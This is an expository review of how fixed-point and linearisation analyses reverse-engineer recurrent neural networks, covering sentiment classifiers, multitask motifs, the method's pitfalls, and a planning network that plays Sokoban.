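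A network can store bits with separate attractors, but to store a number that can take any value it needs a continuous set of fixed points, which is a line attractor for one number and a plane attractor for two. The eigenvalue along the line is close to 1, so the state stays where the last input left it, while displacements away from the line die out. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires storing two numbers. They found a plane made up almost entirely of slow points, with only two fixed points. The state drifted visibly along the plane in 1,000-second simulations, but a normal trial took about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter.

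Sussillo and Barak also used this network to test the linear approximation. They replaced the network with a series of linear systems, always using the one for the nearest slow point. After a new pulse, the replacement stored the new value with a mean squared error of 0.0067 and moved the previous value into second place with an error of 0.074.

A network that has to keep oscillating, rather than hold still like the flip-flop, needs a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that nearby states approach. No state on the loop is fixed, so the search doesn't return the loop itself. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, using a constant input to specify which one. In the middle of each loop they found an unstable fixed point from which states spiral outwards. The speed of rotation around that point closely matched the frequency of the wave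 in all 51 cases, even though the network's states stayed far from the point.

### A line attractor for sentiment

The tasks above were small and had simple inputs. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied fixed-point analysis to networks that read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. They trained four architectures: a standard recurrent network and three gated ones, the LSTM, the GRU and the simpler update-gate network. The training data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They compared these networks with a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order.

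| Test accuracy (%) | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Vanilla | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update gate | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

The worked example is the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Its individual units looked impossible to interpret, but two or three directions in state space accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state over 1,000 test reviews. The search, with a threshold of $q<10^{-8}$, found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve aligned with the output weights. A state's position on the curve therefore represents the network's prediction so far. Words such as "amazing" moved the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" moved it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect.

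The eigenvalues at each fixed point explain why the network's verdict on a review lasts. Nearly all modes decayed quickly, but the slowest had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. The average review was about 175 words long, so its first word keeps about 84% of its effect until the end in the slowest mode and about 17% in a mode with a time constant of 100.

The eigenvectors of the slowest mode show how each word affects the sentiment prediction. Multiplying the left eigenvector by a word's immediate effect on the hidden state gave values of one sign for positive words, the opposite sign for negative words and nearly zero for neutral ones. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve, which acts as a line attractor. The LSTM therefore stores a running total of positive and negative words as its position along that curve.

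Maheswaranathan and colleagues then compared the linear approximation with the full network. When they gave it the network's true previous state, it predicted the next one with an error of about 10%. When it ran on its own output, errors accumulated until its states diverged from the network's, and its classifications became much worse. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so linearity itself did not cause the poor performance. The linearisation is good enough to identify the mechanism here, but it cannot replace the network over a whole review.

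The results were nearly the same for the other architectures and datasets, although a vanilla network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. But a pure counter would ignore word order. In the table, every recurrent network did worse than the bag of words on IMDB, which suggests that there was nothing beyond counting to explain on that dataset. On Yelp, the gated networks did about two points better than the bag of words.

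Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the source of that advantage in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to roughly that of a bag-of-words model. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured how much it changed the network's response to the next word by comparing $J^{\mathrm{inp}}$ before and after. The words with large effects included "not", "never" and "very". These push the state off the line attractor, and it takes five to ten steps to return. During those steps the network responds differently to incoming words, so "good" after "not" lowers the predicted sentiment. A plot of only the two main directions of variation in the hidden state would have missed these excursions, because they lie in other directions. Adding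 such modifier effects to the bag-of-words model recovered more than 90% of the GRU's advantage.

### More than two classes

In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained to sort news articles into three classes keep two running totals. The networks' fixed points formed a flat triangle, with each corner pointing along the output weights of one class. The word "football", for example, moved the state towards the sports corner. Two numbers are enough because the classification depends only on the differences between the three class scores, so adding the same amount to all three changes nothing. In general, $N$ exclusive classes gave a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions (a line for two classes, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four). Aitken and colleagues confirmed the number of dimensions for up to ten classes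 in an artificial language.

The shape formed by the fixed points depends on the structure of the labels. Networks that predicted ratings from one to five stars used a plane, whereas five unrelated classes would have needed four dimensions. The plane's two directions correspond roughly to how favourable and how intense a word is, so "horrible" has a different effect from several uses of "poor". If a text can carry several labels at once, the network has to track each separately. For two emotions, admiration and approval, Aitken and colleagues found two slow modes, whereas a choice between two classes needs only one. In artificial data, the fixed points formed a square.

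They predicted the number of dimensions without examining the network's internals, by counting how often each word occurs in each class and calculating how many independent directions the resulting table contains. The prediction isn't exact, because a strong penalty on large weights during training can reduce the number further.

Results for short queries were less orderly. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained small networks to recognise seven kinds of request to a voice assistant, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The simplex rule predicts six dimensions, but some networks used fewer without losing accuracy. The four networks whose fixed points they list had only three to five attractors, along with saddles.

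A GRU with 16 units had three attractors, but its states at the end of the queries formed seven clusters, each aligned with the output weights for one request. Unless the search missed some attractors, several requests have none of their own, and the network must produce its answer from a state that is still moving. Fixed points would then be only part of the explanation, so *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) treats finding them as the first of three steps, followed by studying the linear dynamics around them and how changing inputs alter those dynamics.

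### Fixed points that move with the input

A constant input can move fixed points, as it did in the one-unit network, and a network can use this to perform several tasks with the same weights. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 tasks from neuroscience. An extra input, the rule, specifies the task. Apart from noise, the inputs change only when a task moves to its next period, for example from showing a stimulus to waiting. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* notes that fixed-point analysis suits these tasks because each period has its own constant input and therefore its own set of fixed points.

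In one task, the network receives a direction as input and must output the same direction after a delay. During the delay, its state stays on a ring attractor, a line attractor closed into a circle, where each point represents an angle. This ring is orthogonal to the output weights, so the state's position on it doesn't affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, a ring appears on which the state's position does affect the output.

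To test whether this was the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input from its waiting value to its response value in 5% steps and searched for fixed points at each one. They found a ring at every step, and it rotated smoothly from one position to the other. They used the same method to compare this task with a second one that required a response in the opposite direction. In the second task, the rule input shifted an unstable fixed point so that the state moved to a different place while the stimulus was on. After that, the network used the same ring for both tasks.

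Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable piece a dynamical motif. It is a set of fixed points, with the movement around them, that carries out a particular computation. Noise-free networks nearly ten times as large also shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing.

Two interventions support this account. In one, Driscoll and colleagues grouped units by the task periods in which they were most active and ablated one group at a time. Ablating a group active during delayed responses harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, the ring could no longer rotate into the directions that affect the output, while the fixed points of the stimulus period barely moved.

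For the other intervention, they trained a network on two tasks that together included the reversal of direction and the ring memory. They then froze all existing weights and trained only a new rule input for the task that needs both. The network learned this task about as quickly as one already trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks without prior training on reversal learned much more slowly, and untrained ones could fail altogether.

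This comparison can show that two tasks share a motif more easily than it can rule out sharing. When the rule input was changed gradually between two of the tasks, the relevant fixed point jumped abruptly. This suggests that the tasks use separate motifs, but a different path through the possible inputs might have connected them. None of the 15 tasks produced a limit cycle, and Driscoll and colleagues caution that fixed points may not capture tasks with continuously changing inputs.

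*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) tracks a moving fixed point in the Continuous Thought Machine, here an image classifier that updates its state over a series of internal steps, or ticks. Each tick has one attracting fixed point, and the state trails it by one tick. Over 128 images, the state's average distance was 5.9 from the previous fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. The spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Jacobian, was below 1 at every fixed point, as stability requires. It was also below 1 in an untrained copy, with a median of 0.05. This comparison was needed to show that attraction in this network comes with the architecture.

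### Learning the linearisations with the network

The standard procedure leaves two practical problems. It returns a list of fixed points without a rule for which one to use at a given state, and its errors build up over many steps. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, address both by training the approximation together with the network. A small helper network $E$ looks at the approximation's last state $a_{t-1}$ and proposes a point $e_t$ to linearise around. The next state then follows from the recurrent network's own Jacobians at that point:

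$$e_t=E(a_{t-1}),\qquad a_t-e_t=J^{\mathrm{rec}}(e_t)\,(a_{t-1}-e_t)+J^{\mathrm{inp}}(e_t)\,(x_t-x^*).$$

$J^{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the Jacobian from step 5 of the procedure. The training objective rewards both systems for solving the task and adds two penalties. The penalty on $\lVert e_t-F(e_t,x^*)\rVert^2$ pushes the proposed points towards fixed points, and the penalty on $\lVert a_t-h_t\rVert^2$ keeps the approximation close to the network. After training, the linear system can run through a whole trial by itself. In two artificial tasks, it did this with a smaller error than the standard method, even though the standard method received the network's true previous state at every step.

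One of these tasks illustrates the roles of the two kinds of eigenvector. The network receives two noisy streams, labelled motion and colour, and a constant context signal that indicates which one to add up. In each context, Smith and colleagues found a line attractor with one eigenvalue of 1. The left eigenvector for that eigenvalue was strongly aligned with the relevant stream and almost perpendicular to the other, so the irrelevant stream entered the network without moving the state along the line. A network trained in the ordinary way reached basically the same solution.

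They also built the method into a model of recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. In that model, the linear system turned out to be the same at every moment of every reach.

On the 3-bit flip-flop, by contrast, joint training changed the solution. A GRU with ordinary training had stable fixed points for the memories and saddles between them, much like Sussillo and Barak's network. The jointly trained GRU relied on eight fixed points that were only marginally stable, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and had no saddles between them. When joint training started from the ordinary GRU's weights, it converted that GRU's solution into the new one.

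*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the layout of fixed points as conserved across networks trained on the same task, but here two GRUs of the same size solved the same task with different layouts. Explaining an existing network therefore requires analysing its original weights, because joint training may replace its mechanism with one that is easier to linearise.

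## When does fixed-point analysis mislead?

Fixed-point analysis describes a network by the states where it would come to rest if its input stopped changing. This description can mislead if the input never stops changing, if the search misses some of these states, or if the network computes without coming to rest. It can also be right for one network and wrong for another that learned the same task. Neuroscientists face a further problem because the network they analyze is often a model fitted to recordings, not the brain itself.

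### Inputs that keep changing

The constant input that the analysis assumes suits the flip-flop better than a sentiment classifier, which receives a new word at every step.

The one-unit network $h\to\tanh(1.5h+x)$ shows how fixed points can mislead when the input varies. Without input, it has stable fixed points at about ±0.859, so it can store one bit. If the input alternates between 2 and −2, the state settles into alternating between about 0.723 and −0.723 whatever its starting value, so the stored bit is lost. The state reaches neither ±0.859 nor the fixed points for constant inputs of 2 and −2, which are at about ±0.998.

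*Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2019) starts from runs with real input instead, using echo state networks trained on a two-bit flip-flop task. These networks keep random recurrent weights and learn only an output layer, whose output feeds back into the network. The paper's algorithm follows a run and builds a graph with stable fixed points as nodes and the switches between them as arrows. It also estimates how large a disturbance each switch requires, like the pulse of 1.29 that flips the one-unit network. The graph helped to explain the network's errors. It also showed that the state moves in some directions only while switching, so a plot of the main directions of variation could miss the switches, as it would miss the effect of "not" in the sentiment network. The method suits tasks with a finite number of stable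 states, so it is a poor fit for reading text.

The joint training used by Smith and colleagues offers a more general check. They expect their linear system to fail only where switching between linearisations around fixed points can't describe the network. If training went well and the system still failed, that would suggest the network can't be described this way.

### Points that the search misses

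Each run of the numerical search finds at most one fixed point, and no number of runs can prove that every fixed point has been found. The results also depend heavily on the starting states. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six starting states for each of two rhythms, consisting of the network's average activity during that rhythm and five slightly disturbed copies. Such a search can find a fixed point near the rhythm, but it provides little information about the rest of the state space.

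Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, replace separate searches with a curve that runs through the fixed points. Let $f(v)=\tanh(Wv)-v$ be the change that one update makes to a state $v$. The researcher picks any direction $c$ and looks for all states that the update moves along that direction, forwards or backwards:

$$f(v)=\alpha c .$$

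For $N$ units, this gives $N$ equations in $N+1$ unknowns (the state and the number $\alpha$), and the solutions normally form a curve called the directional fiber. Every fixed point lies on this curve for any $c$, because a state $v$ with $f(v)=0$ solves the equation with $\alpha=0$. The method follows the curve in small steps and records each point where $\alpha$ passes through zero. For the one-unit network without input, the curve is the whole number line, so the method passes the fixed points −0.859, 0 and 0.859 in turn.

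In larger networks the curve can have several separate pieces, and following one piece misses the points on the others. On one 64-unit network, Katz and Reggia's method found 694 fixed points that an existing local search had missed, while the local search found 476 that their method had missed. So the network had at least 1,170 fixed points, and neither list was close to complete. Rounding errors made the status of at most 86 points doubtful, too few to explain why Katz and Reggia's method found more.

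Every fixed point can be found in some restricted networks. If each unit is either off or responds linearly, the state space splits into regions, and finding a fixed point within a region only requires solving a set of linear equations. The number of regions is usually enormous, but if the network's weight matrix has low rank, the state can reach only some of them. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) used this to find all 17 fixed points of one network, while an approximate method given the same amount of computation generally missed some. Even then, the exact search can require too much computation at moderate rank.

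Running the search for too long causes a different error. A plane of slow points may contain a few true fixed points, and a simulation that runs until the network's state stops changing will return only those. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) therefore tested how well the points found after different numbers of relaxation steps could decode a network's position on new runs. Accuracy began to fall at around 25 steps, a sign that further relaxation was reaching points irrelevant to the task.

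These errors most affect claims that something is absent. A researcher can confirm that a network uses a known saddle by pushing the state across it, but the claim that a network has only three attractors depends on the search having found every attractor.

### Line attractors that are not quite there

The usual justification for linearising is the Hartman–Grobman theorem. It guarantees that a network behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation close to a hyperbolic fixed point, meaning one where no eigenvalue of the Jacobian has an absolute value of exactly 1. On a line attractor, the eigenvalue along the line is exactly 1, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the linear approximation can be wrong. For example, the updates $h\to h-h^3$ and $h\to h+h^3$ both have a slope of 1 at zero, so the linear approximation predicts that a small displacement will stay where it is. But the first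 update slowly pulls nearby states back to zero, and the second pushes them away. Smith and colleagues note this gap in the theory but report that it has caused little trouble in practice.

Exact line attractors are also very fragile. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two neurons that inhibit each other:

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+[1-x_2]_+,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2+[1-x_1]_+ .$$

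The dot means rate of change, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Whenever both activities are positive and add up to 1, nothing changes, so the pair can store any division between them. The eigenvalues are 0 along this line of fixed points and −2 across it. (An eigenvalue of 0 in continuous time corresponds to 1 in discrete time.) If the inhibition is 1% stronger, the eigenvalue along the line becomes 0.01. The line of fixed points becomes two attractors with a saddle between them, and any difference between the neurons grows until one of them is silent. If the inhibition is 1% weaker, the eigenvalue becomes −0.01, the line becomes a single attractor, and every stored value drifts towards an even split.

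Over a short time, though, the weaker inhibition has little effect. The stored difference shrinks by about 10% in 10 time units and takes 500 to shrink by more than 99%. Ságodi and colleagues use an existing result on persistent manifolds to show that such slow drift is general. If a bounded set of fixed points attracts nearby states strongly enough, a sufficiently small change to the network leaves a set of the same shape close by, which still attracts nearby states and along which they drift slowly. The average memory error after a time $t$ is at most $t$ times the fastest drift speed. Conversely, a network with such a slow set is only a small change away from a true continuous attractor.

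These slow sets appeared in networks trained to keep track of an angle. The networks covered five designs, including LSTMs and GRUs, at three sizes, with ten training runs for each combination. Every solution had a ring along which the state drifted slowly, usually with alternating stable points and saddles on it and occasionally with limit cycles. When the training sequences were 256 steps long, the drift bounded the error over those steps. After that, the error depended on the number of stable points, because the state eventually settles at one of them. Two networks could therefore perform equally well for 256 steps and very differently later.

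This reply justifies using the line attractor to describe behaviour over a stated length of time. The speed of drift and the strength of attraction towards the line then matter more than the exact number of fixed points. The reply is conditional, because Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the hidden states during training, which favours solutions that attract nearby states. Their theorem doesn't rule out other ways of storing a number.

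### Memory that keeps moving

Fixed-point analysis can mislead when a network is a chain in which each unit passes its value to the next. With three units, an input to the first reaches the second after one step and the third after two. All three eigenvalues of the Jacobian are 0, which would suggest that the input vanishes at once. The eigenvector formula for past inputs fails because the matrix doesn't have enough independent eigenvectors. Multiplying the Jacobian by itself gives the right answer, since its square still carries the first unit's value to the third. Without input, the only fixed point is the state in which every unit is 0, and finding it reveals nothing about the network's memory.

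Training can also produce networks whose state is still moving when it reaches the target. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 two-neuron networks to go from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 time units. Some had a stable fixed point near the target, and some had a limit cycle that passed close to it. Others moved through the target at the right moment and then decayed to zero. In these networks, fixed-point analysis finds the resting state at zero, which is where the network goes after finishing the task.

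*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) looks for unusual solutions by training networks one after another and penalizing activity that a linear map could predict from earlier networks. On every task, the resulting networks worked without fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds, and tended to hold information in directions that changed over time. Some also coped better with difficult conditions outside the training range. These results show that the tasks allow such solutions, but ordinary training may seldom find them, because the networks needed a special penalty to appear.

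Chaotic networks are even harder to analyze. *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that even the location of the fixed points is unknown in high-dimensional systems.

For tasks that depend on movement, Turner and colleagues mapped each network's states as a small directed graph. They ran the network for long stretches, interrupted by the inputs that can occur in the task, and merged states with the same output and the same input-dependent past and future. A limit cycle appears in the graph as a node with an arrow back to itself. The method doesn't require a fixed point, but the graph covers only the inputs that the researcher tried.

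### The same task, different solutions

If every network trained on a task learned the same mechanism, explaining one would be enough. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested whether they do in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, using 2,880 networks for each of three tasks: the 3-bit flip-flop, sine waves, and adding up one of two noisy inputs. They trained each of the 96 combinations of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty from 30 random starts.

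"Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks" first compared geometry by measuring how well a linear map could align the activity of two networks. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function. A trained network could even resemble an untrained one more than it resembled a trained network with another activation function, so similar geometry is weak evidence of a similar computation. For the flip-flop task, the paper then graphed how each network's fixed points were connected, by starting the network 100 times near each point and recording where it went. These graphs were very similar across architectures. In the task of adding up noisy inputs, all architectures used approximate line attractors, but the standard networks stored the total in one slow mode while the gated ones spread it over many.

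The flip-flop comparison was biased towards agreement. It required networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the less than 10% of networks that differed from the most common number. That was too few to overturn the result, but the discarded networks were the most likely to use a different mechanism.

Turner and colleagues found much more variety. They trained 400 standard networks on each of three timing and memory tasks, with 20 to 50 units and otherwise identical settings. On a task that required comparing two pulses separated by a delay, one network stored the size of the first pulse at a slow point, while another stored it in a limit cycle. Both performed well on the training data, but the second network's output began to oscillate with longer delays and larger pulses. On a task of reproducing a time interval, the 400 networks fell into a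 handful of types, four of them common.

Turner and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2019 study to the choice of tasks and to their tests with unfamiliar inputs. Network size may be another reason. Turner's networks were smaller than any in the 2019 study, and Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* that larger networks differed less from one another. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 random starts for each condition, and stopped training when networks on the same task reached a similar error.

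Huang and colleagues also made the tasks harder, for example by asking a network to remember more channels at once. In all four tasks, the networks' dynamics became more alike, as did their performance on trials of twice the usual length. Their weights differed more, even after accounting for the arbitrary order of the units. Harder tasks seem to allow fewer mechanisms, but many sets of weights can implement each one. Because the measure of dynamics has no fixed scale, it can rank one group of networks as more varied than another, but researchers have to inspect the networks themselves to decide whether two of them use the same mechanism.

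### Models fitted to partial recordings

Neuroscientists can rarely measure a brain's connections directly, so many train a recurrent network to reproduce recorded activity and then analyse that network. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested this approach on two simulated circuits with known mechanisms. Both circuits added up an input over time, but one was a line attractor and the other was a feedforward chain with extra links from every stage to the last.

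A linear model with five hidden dimensions was fitted to recordings of 5% of the neurons in each circuit. Both fitted models reproduced the recordings very well and appeared to be line attractors. A common score for line attractors, $\log_2(\tau_1/\tau_2)$, compares the two longest time constants. Earlier work had treated anything above 1 as evidence of a line attractor, and both models scored above 6. The result for the second circuit is wrong because a five-dimensional model can't represent that circuit's long chain, so it can only produce a long memory with an eigenvalue close to 1.

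The error depends on the circuit. When the true circuit was a line attractor, the model recovered it even from a small sample of neurons. False attractors appeared when the circuit worked through one-way connections, and in nonlinear versions the fitted models also produced limit cycles that the circuits didn't have. Several fitting methods had the same problem. A good fit therefore offers little protection, and *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* also warns that accurate reconstruction of activity can be an unreliable sign of accurate dynamics. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) adds that with very sparse sampling, reconstructed dynamics can differ widely from the true dynamics even when the researcher knows the circuit's equations.

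Recording every neuron doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) tested inference methods on unlimited data from every cell of simulated circuits. The methods still tended to infer connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but not connected. This bias arose when the model used for inference differed from the true dynamics, as any model of a real brain will.

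Knowing the wiring and disturbing the system directly can both help identify the correct mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish. An unconstrained model explained the activity of one group of neurons by recurrent dynamics within the group, but the real cause was input from another group. A second model, given a list of the connections between groups but not their strengths, recovered the signs of the connections and the pattern of their strengths. When both models were pushed into an extreme state, the unconstrained one oscillated, while the second relaxed much as the real circuit did.

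### A microprocessor as a test case

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what standard neuroscience methods could reveal about a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles, down to its individual transistors, and treated three video games as its behaviours. They removed transistors one at a time, related each transistor's activity to the brightness of the screen, and reduced the whole chip's activity to a few components.

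The methods found real patterns but didn't recover how the chip processes information. For example, some transistors were necessary for only one of the games, but it would be wrong to conclude that a transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*, because it performs an elementary operation that this game happens to need. The same mistake is easy to make when ablating a unit in a neural network, particularly with only a few tasks to compare.

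"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" didn't test fixed-point analysis, so it is weaker evidence about that method than about the ones it tested. A processor is also an odd stand-in for a trained network, since engineers designed it in separate modules and a clock drives it through discrete states. The study's lesson is that complete data don't make up for a method aimed at the wrong question. A researcher who intervened on groups of transistors to test a hypothesis about registers or adders might have got much further.

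### What full access solves

In an artificial network, researchers can read every unit and weight, so they can compute the Jacobian directly from the network's update rule. The false line attractor in the feedforward chain then disappears, because the true eigenvalues are all zero. It can reappear if researchers fit a small model to only a few directions of the hidden state, because they are again observing only part of the network.

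Full access also makes the other problems easier to detect. Researchers can measure how far a run on real input stays from the nearest fixed point, push the state along and across a supposed line attractor, and run trials much longer than those used in training. They can also retrain a small network many times and count the mechanisms that appear, though this would cost too much for a large language model.

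Even access to all the weights of a large network doesn't provide a complete list of its fixed points or make a line attractor hyperbolic. A network that computes through transients still needs a different kind of analysis. Mechanisms can also differ between training runs, but how much this matters depends on the purpose. A neuroscientist who uses a trained network as a model of the brain needs to know whether another run would have produced a different mechanism, while someone explaining a particular released model needs only the mechanism in that model.

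## How completely has any recurrent network been reverse-engineered?

Researchers have explained a few tiny recurrent networks almost completely, and much of a far larger one with 1.29 million parameters. They tested these explanations against different standards. For the large network, they tested whether they could use the explanation to predict and redirect its behaviour. For some of the small ones, they tested whether a short program could replace the network. The strictest standard is to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights alone.

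### Evidence that a Sokoban network plans

The large network plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network uses a 2019 design called the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, whose hidden state is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one cell per board square, and each cell's update depends on the cells around it. The network runs its three layers three times before every move and carries the state over to the next move, so it is recurrent in both depth and time. Training rewarded it for placing boxes on targets and slightly penalized each move. It received no model of the game's rules and no planning algorithm.

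In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a network plans anyway by training probes to predict the direction, if any, in which the next box would leave each square. A probe given only the 32 numbers one layer held for a square did far better than one given the raw board. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so each part of the state seems to hold the plan for its own square.

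They then built 200 levels in which the player can reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and added the probe's direction vectors to the state to make the player take the long one. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. Random vectors of similar length worked about 30% of the time, so disturbing the state at random often diverted the player too. Forcing a box onto a longer route worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

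Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on the 1.29-million-parameter network, using difficult levels from a standard collection. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the network's state along the probe's vectors changed the next push as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative push directions and counted a success in any that didn't immediately ruin the level. Even by this more lenient count, edits using a probe for the player's movements succeeded in only 20.7% of cases.

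### How the network builds a plan

Probes can locate a plan but don't show how it arises. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the same network by hand and found that many can be read without a probe. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the network will push a box to the right. They call 59 of these "path channels" because they hold planned moves of the boxes or the player. Another 16 hold the next move or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

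The weights between channels are small grids called kernels, which determine how activity on one square affects the squares around it. A box pushed right lands one square to the right, where the network can push it again. One kernel therefore copies activity in the "box right" channel one square to the right, which extends a path forwards from the box. Another copies it one square to the left, which extends a path backwards from the target. The kernels that pass activity between channels for different directions are weaker, so a path usually runs straight until something blocks it.

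Walls produce negative activity, which the same kernels carry back along the path, erasing its last few squares. In one test level, a path growing backwards from the target passed a junction and reached a dead end. The negative activity spread back to the junction, and the path took the other branch. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the activity at the wall positive, the path continued straight through the wall.

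They repeated this intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in channels for moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, but in only 48.9% in channels for the next ten or so steps. Negative activity has other uses in the short-term channels, which may explain the gap, but the experiment didn't separate its different uses.

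One of those uses is to settle conflicts between plans. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so soon only the strongest remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels between the two competing channels left both routes active. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so the network can store a later push across a square that another box has to cross first.

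In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing several plans. The 2025 results count against that conclusion because partial paths coexist and compete. However, the network doesn't compare the paths' lengths. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues loaded two unfinished routes into the starting state, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, it chose the shorter one. Short routes normally win because they are finished first.

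Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained model that optimizes for an objective through its own internal search. The network's selection among paths supports this description. It selects for a path that connects early and strongly, which only approximates the reward it was trained on.

### How much of the network this explains

The main test of the channel labels was to erase the information a group of channels carried over from the previous step, while still letting the group respond to the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing more channels would do more damage in any case, but erasing random sets of 37 path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

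A second test edited channels according to their labels in 10,000 situations, to make the network choose a different move.

| What the edit changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe, from 2024 | 82.5% |
| Player-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Player-movement probe, from 2024 | 20.7% |
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |

The last row is the least informative, because those channels feed the output directly. For boxes, reading the channels is only slightly better than using a probe, but it is much simpler and leads to the weights responsible.

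The explanation also led to a fix that worked. On boards much larger than those in training, activity faded before long paths could connect. Multiplying the state-update kernels by 1.2 raised the largest zigzag level the network could solve from 15×15 to 25×25 squares. The network's output stage accepts only 10×10 boards, so a small probe replaced it for this test. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, also had path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions.

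None of these percentages measures how much of the network's behaviour the explanation covers. The closest measure is how well a linear model predicts each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the moves the network later made. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activity, which accounts for roughly 44% of its variation. Without the future moves, the correlation was 0.21. Taufeeque and colleagues regard 0.66 as a lower bound, because the linear model leaves out rejected plans and gradual changes.

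Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering as partial, and some of its simplifications are large. The clean patterns of the extension kernels are averages, and most individual kernels deviate from them. The analysis mostly ignores the cell state, a second memory inside each layer, although replacing it with its average at the start of every step lowered performance by 21%. It also doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

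### Why thinking steps help

The network solves more levels if it processes the same board several times before it can move. Six of these thinking steps raised its success rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. The extra steps help because activity moves only one square each time a layer runs, so a long path takes several steps to connect, and a bad path blocked by an obstacle takes more steps to erase. Bush and colleagues found that the plans they decoded from their own network became more accurate over 15 extra passes through the layers.

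Without extra thinking steps, the network may make an irreversible push before its plan is ready. Taufeeque and colleagues found that, in levels the network solved only with thinking steps, it placed the first box about four moves too early when it didn't have them.

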